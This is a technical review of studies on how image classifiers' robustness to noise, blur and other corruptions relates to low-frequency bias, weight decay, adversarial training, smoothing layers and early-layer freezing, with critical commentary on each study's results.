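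The trade-off is also avoidable. AutoAugment is a set of image transformations that its designers tuned for accuracy on clean images. A network trained with it reached 78.3% accuracy under shot noise, 88.4% under Gaussian blur and 94.6% in fog, all higher than the ordinary network. So a network that improves on blurred images hasn't necessarily lost low-frequency robustness, and won't necessarily do worse under noise.

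### Smooth filters after adversarial training

Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, looked inside adversarially trained networks to see how they block noise. They compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of the image classifiers AlexNet, ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet.

The total variation of a filter measures its roughness by adding up the differences between neighbouring weights. Adversarial training lowered the average total variation from 110.2 to 63.6 in AlexNet and from 36.5 to 22.8 in GoogLeNet. In ResNet-50 the average rose slightly, from 18.4 to 20.0, although the first-layer filters became smoother.

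Total variation has the same weakness as Lu's SSR, because halving every weight in a filter also halves its total variation. A second test by Chen and colleagues avoids most of this problem. They ran clean and slightly noisy images through both AlexNets and measured the roughness of the first layer's outputs. Noise made most of the ordinary network's outputs rougher but barely changed those of the adversarially trained one. Smaller weights alone don't explain this result, because shrinking a filter would reduce the clean and noisy values by the same factor.

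The accuracy results are less consistent. Chen and colleagues tested each pair of networks only on corrupted versions of images that both had classified correctly when clean. Each cell gives the accuracy of the ordinary network and then of the adversarially trained one:

| Corruption | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 10.8%, 56.0% | 56.4%, 26.6% | 45.7%, 33.6% |
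| Gaussian blur | 21.3%, 22.2% | 32.6%, 23.8% | 26.8%, 29.3% |
| Defocus blur | 23.9%, 27.5% | 39.1%, 26.0% | 52.4%, 37.4% |
| Fog | 27.7%, 1.6% | 65.2%, 12.0% | 64.5%, 3.7% |
| Contrast | 18.1%, 1.9% | 79.0%, 22.3% | 61.5%, 3.4% |

AlexNet became much more accurate under Gaussian noise, as expected from its smooth first-layer filters. GoogLeNet's filters also became smoother, but its accuracy under noise fell by almost 30 points. ResNet-50 did slightly better under Gaussian blur and much worse under Gaussian noise, which is similar to Lu's result, but it also did much worse under defocus blur. GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 are the best evidence outside weight decay that a network can have smooth filters and still be fragile under noise.

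The strength of the noise may be part of the reason. The adversarial images in training differed from the originals by a norm of at most 3, while even the mildest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C has a norm of about 31. Strong noise also lowers contrast when the software clips pixel values to the range from 0 to 1. With a standard deviation of 0.3, black pixels average 0.12 and white ones 0.88, so the gap shrinks by about a quarter. GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 lost most of their accuracy at low contrast after adversarial training, which may partly explain why they failed on noisy images. But AlexNet also failed at low contrast and still improved under noise, so lower contrast can't be the whole explanation. Testing all three pairs with weaker, unclipped noise would show how much of the accuracy loss comes from lower contrast.

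### Averaging inside the network

A network can also low-pass filter its own activations by averaging neighbouring values, which needs no training. Averaging four values with independent noise cuts the noise variance to a quarter.

Park and Kim (2021), in *Blurs Behave Like Ensembles*, added smoothing layers to networks just before each reduction in resolution. Each layer limits the size of activations, sets negative values to zero and then averages over 2×2 blocks. These layers made a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet more accurate on images with high-frequency noise. They also improved the average score of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100-C, the CIFAR-100 version of the corruption benchmark. That score depends on the probability the network gives the correct class, not only on whether its top answer is right.

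Park and Kim used the same weight decay with and without smoothing, so weight decay can't explain the improvement. But the smoothing layers also raised clean accuracy and made the loss vary more gradually as the weights changed, which may have contributed to the improvement for reasons unrelated to spatial frequency. Averaging without first limiting the activations made some networks worse. These were pre-activation networks, which apply normalisation and ReLU before each convolution instead of after it.

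In *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025) worked out how much Gaussian noise a network's first convolution passes on. For white noise, the output noise power is the input noise power times the sum of the kernel's squared weights. A kernel that averages over k×k pixels has k² weights of 1/k², so it passes 1/k² of the noise power, which is 1/9 for a 3×3 kernel and 1/36 for a 6×6 one. Kim and colleagues prove that the noise power shrinks at least this fast with kernel size, up to a constant factor, for any family of kernels whose response falls off quickly enough at high frequencies.

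An L2 penalty keeps the sum of squared weights small, so weight decay reduces the noise that passes through a layer without normalisation. As in the linear model, though, the ratio of image to noise improves only if the kernel also changes shape.

Kim and colleagues also ranked 1,174 pre-trained models by their accuracy on ImageNet images, with and without noise, and recorded how many places each model gained or lost when they added noise. Vision transformers with larger patches, which act as larger first-layer kernels, gained more places. In one pair, the model with 32-pixel patches gained 506 places and the one with 16-pixel patches gained 375.

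This ranking is misleading because a model that starts near the bottom has more places to gain. The two models lost almost the same amount of accuracy, 16.5 and 16.9 percentage points. In another family, models with larger patches lost more accuracy yet gained more places. Those with patches of 8, 16 and 32 pixels lost 12.3, 13.3 and 15.4 points and gained 27, 65 and 327 places. In every such comparison that Kim and colleagues list, the model with smaller patches was more accurate under noise.

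Their result for image resolution is more convincing. They list 12 pairs of vision transformers that differ only in input resolution, and in all 12 the lower-resolution model lost fewer points under noise. Shrinking a noisy image averages out some of the noise, but this explanation works only if the noise is present before the image is shrunk.

Kim and colleagues also trained ResNet-50s on five smaller datasets, changing one part of the design at a time. Accuracy under noise improved with larger kernels in the first layer, smaller images, and average pooling instead of max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each block. Average pooling raised accuracy on noisy pictures of aircraft from 27.3% to 43.1%, but on noisy pictures of birds only from 26.1% to 26.8%.

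Max pooling is a nonlinear step that turns fine noise into a coarse error. If four pixels have the same true brightness and independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the largest value is on average about 1.03σ too bright. A ReLU has a similar effect, which is one possible explanation for Lu's noise result. The pooling experiment makes it more plausible that such errors matter in trained networks. But they would explain Lu's result only if weight decay also made them larger or more harmful, which Kim and colleagues didn't test.

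### A penalty on high-frequency responses

The intervention most similar to Lu's is a training penalty that discourages a network from responding to fine detail. In *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs*, Ranabhat, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied one to a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the same architecture and dataset that Lu used. In each of the first three convolutional layers, they ran the convolution on both the layer's normal input and a blurred copy. The penalty was the average squared difference between the two outputs, which is small when the layer ignores the detail that blurring removes.

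| Test images | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84.82% | 84.23% |
| All corruptions, average | 68.33% | 68.60% |
| Blur, average | 70.89% | 72.82% |
| Noise, average | 51.53% | 49.62% |
| Gaussian noise | 45.07% | 44.77% |
| Shot noise | 52.90% | 53.02% |
| Speckle noise | 54.72% | 54.79% |
| Impulse noise | 53.44% | 45.91% |
| Fog | 70.78% | 68.84% |
| Contrast | 53.79% | 52.55% |

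As in Lu's results, the penalty improved accuracy under blur and reduced it under noise, but almost the entire loss came from impulse noise. Average accuracy on the other three types of noise changed by only 0.04 points, so the penalty made no real difference under Gaussian noise, the type that Lu tested. Ranabhat and colleagues suggest that accuracy fell under noise because the penalty may suppress fine details that the network needs to tell some classes apart.

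It isn't clear why impulse noise is an exception, since Yin and colleagues' low-pass filter improved accuracy under impulse noise by almost 6 points. Ranabhat and colleagues give one score per method with no measure of variation between runs, so chance may account for some of the drop. The gain on blur looks more reliable because accuracy rose on all five types of blur, by 1.1 to 2.7 points.

The penalty may also have been weaker than intended. Like SSR, it depends on the size of the weights as well as the shape of the kernels, so a network with batch normalisation could reduce the penalty by shrinking its weights, without becoming less sensitive to fine detail. Dividing the penalty by the average squared size of the normal output would prevent this.

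Ranabhat and colleagues tested a network with push-pull layers, a design inspired by inhibition between neurons in the visual system. It averaged 14 points higher accuracy than the ordinary ResNet-18 under noise, but the same accuracy under blur. Robustness to noise and robustness to blur can therefore vary separately.

### Low-frequency bias across ImageNet models

These experiments each changed one or two things about a network. Another approach is to collect many trained networks and check whether those with a stronger low-frequency preference are also more robust. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, did this with 48 ResNet-50s. All were trained only on ImageNet, but with different methods, including data augmentation, adversarial training and contrastive learning.

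To measure low-frequency bias, Gavrikov and Keuper tested each model on images that contained only the lowest 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the frequency spectrum. They divided each accuracy by the model's accuracy on clean images and averaged the four ratios. The standard ResNet-50 scored 0.63.

They then ranked the models by this score and by their performance on four groups of tests, and calculated how closely the rankings agreed. Across all 48 models, low-frequency bias had no meaningful correlation with accuracy on ordinary test images, corrupted images, or drawings and stylised pictures. It correlated only with robustness to adversarial attacks.

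A stronger low-frequency bias went with somewhat better accuracy on corrupted images among models without adversarial training, but with worse accuracy among adversarially trained models. These opposite trends can cancel out when the two groups are pooled, so the lack of an overall correlation doesn't show that low-frequency bias has no effect.

The study also can't settle Lu's claims because its robustness score averages results across all the corruptions in ImageNet-C and ImageNet-C-bar and a set of naturally difficult photographs. Opposite effects on different corruptions could therefore cancel out.

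The bias score is also close to a blur test, so a correlation between it and accuracy on blurred images would mostly show that two ways of removing detail have similar effects. Because the score is a ratio, it can also favour a model that has less accuracy to lose.

Even if low-frequency bias and robustness were clearly correlated, the bias might not be the cause, because training methods change many things about a model at once. Gavrikov and Keuper also found that models with some ability to recognise high-pass filtered images tended to do better on everything except adversarial attacks. They don't conclude that high frequencies cause this, partly because even the best of these models recognised only 9% of such images on average.

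Gavrikov and Keuper have released all 48 models, so other researchers could compare low-frequency bias with accuracy under Gaussian noise alone, separately for models with and without adversarial training. This would test Lu's explanation more directly, although it would still not isolate the effect of weight decay.

### How early layers change during training

If low-frequency features make a network robust, it might be most robust early in training, before it learns fine detail. Yang and colleagues found something similar in the first layers of a ResNet-18 when they compared the features these layers computed from clean images and from corrupted versions at several points in training. The two sets of features became less similar as training went on, especially for severe corruptions, and an estimate of the information they shared also fell. Neither measure declined steadily in the deeper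 layers.

To test whether these changes matter, Yang and colleagues froze the early layers at their weights from different points in training and retrained the rest of the network. When they perturbed the input, the loss rose less steeply if the frozen weights came from early in training.

The researchers turned this into two training methods. One stops updating the early layers after a few epochs. The other trains normally at first, then resets the early layers to an earlier state and updates them only very slowly. On ImageNet-C, the first method raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 39.2% to 42.5%, and the second raised it to 43.1%. When they combined the methods with others, such as dropout, clean accuracy usually fell by about 2 points. Both methods reduced errors on images with added middle- and high-frequency waves, which again links lower sensitivity to fine detail with better robustness.

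However, the early layers may not need to learn anything for this to work. Yang and colleagues froze the layers at different epochs, from 0 to 40, and accuracy on corrupted images was slightly higher the earlier they froze them. Layers frozen at epoch 0 keep their random starting weights, which have equal expected power at every frequency. So at least some of the improvement doesn't depend on low-pass kernels in those layers.

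Yang and colleagues compared training times rather than decay strengths, so their results are only indirect evidence about weight decay, but they suggest another explanation for Lu's noise result. Without weight decay, the effective learning rate of normalised layers falls during training, which acts as a mild form of freezing. Weight decay keeps the early layers changing. If changes late in training make those layers less robust, weight decay could make a network more fragile under noise even without a low-frequency preference.

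Evidence that freezing the early layers helps specifically with noise would make this explanation more convincing, but Yang and colleagues mostly report averages over many corruptions. Researchers could test it by repeating Lu's experiment with the early layers frozen after the first few epochs. If the two networks then lost accuracy equally fast under noise, the late changes in those layers would be the likely cause of Lu's result.
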